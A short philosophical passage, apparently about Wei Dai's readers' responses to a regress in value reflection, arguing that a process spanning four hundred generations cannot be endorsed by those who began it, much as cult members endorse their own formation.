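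Some of Dai's readers think people should accept the regress. One suggested that humans have no complete set of true values to discover, and have to extend the values they do have when they meet something new. Another said that people get to specify the parts of a reflection process that are underspecified. A third thought values can legitimately develop in several directions, but that any acceptable process should reject slavery and keep people out of cults.

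This may be a reasonable position for an individual, who can remember having endorsed the process. But if the reflection lasts four hundred generations, the people who endorsed the process at the start will not be alive at the end. Their descendants will have inherited both the process and the values by which they judge it, and members of a cult would also say that they endorsed the process that formed their values.
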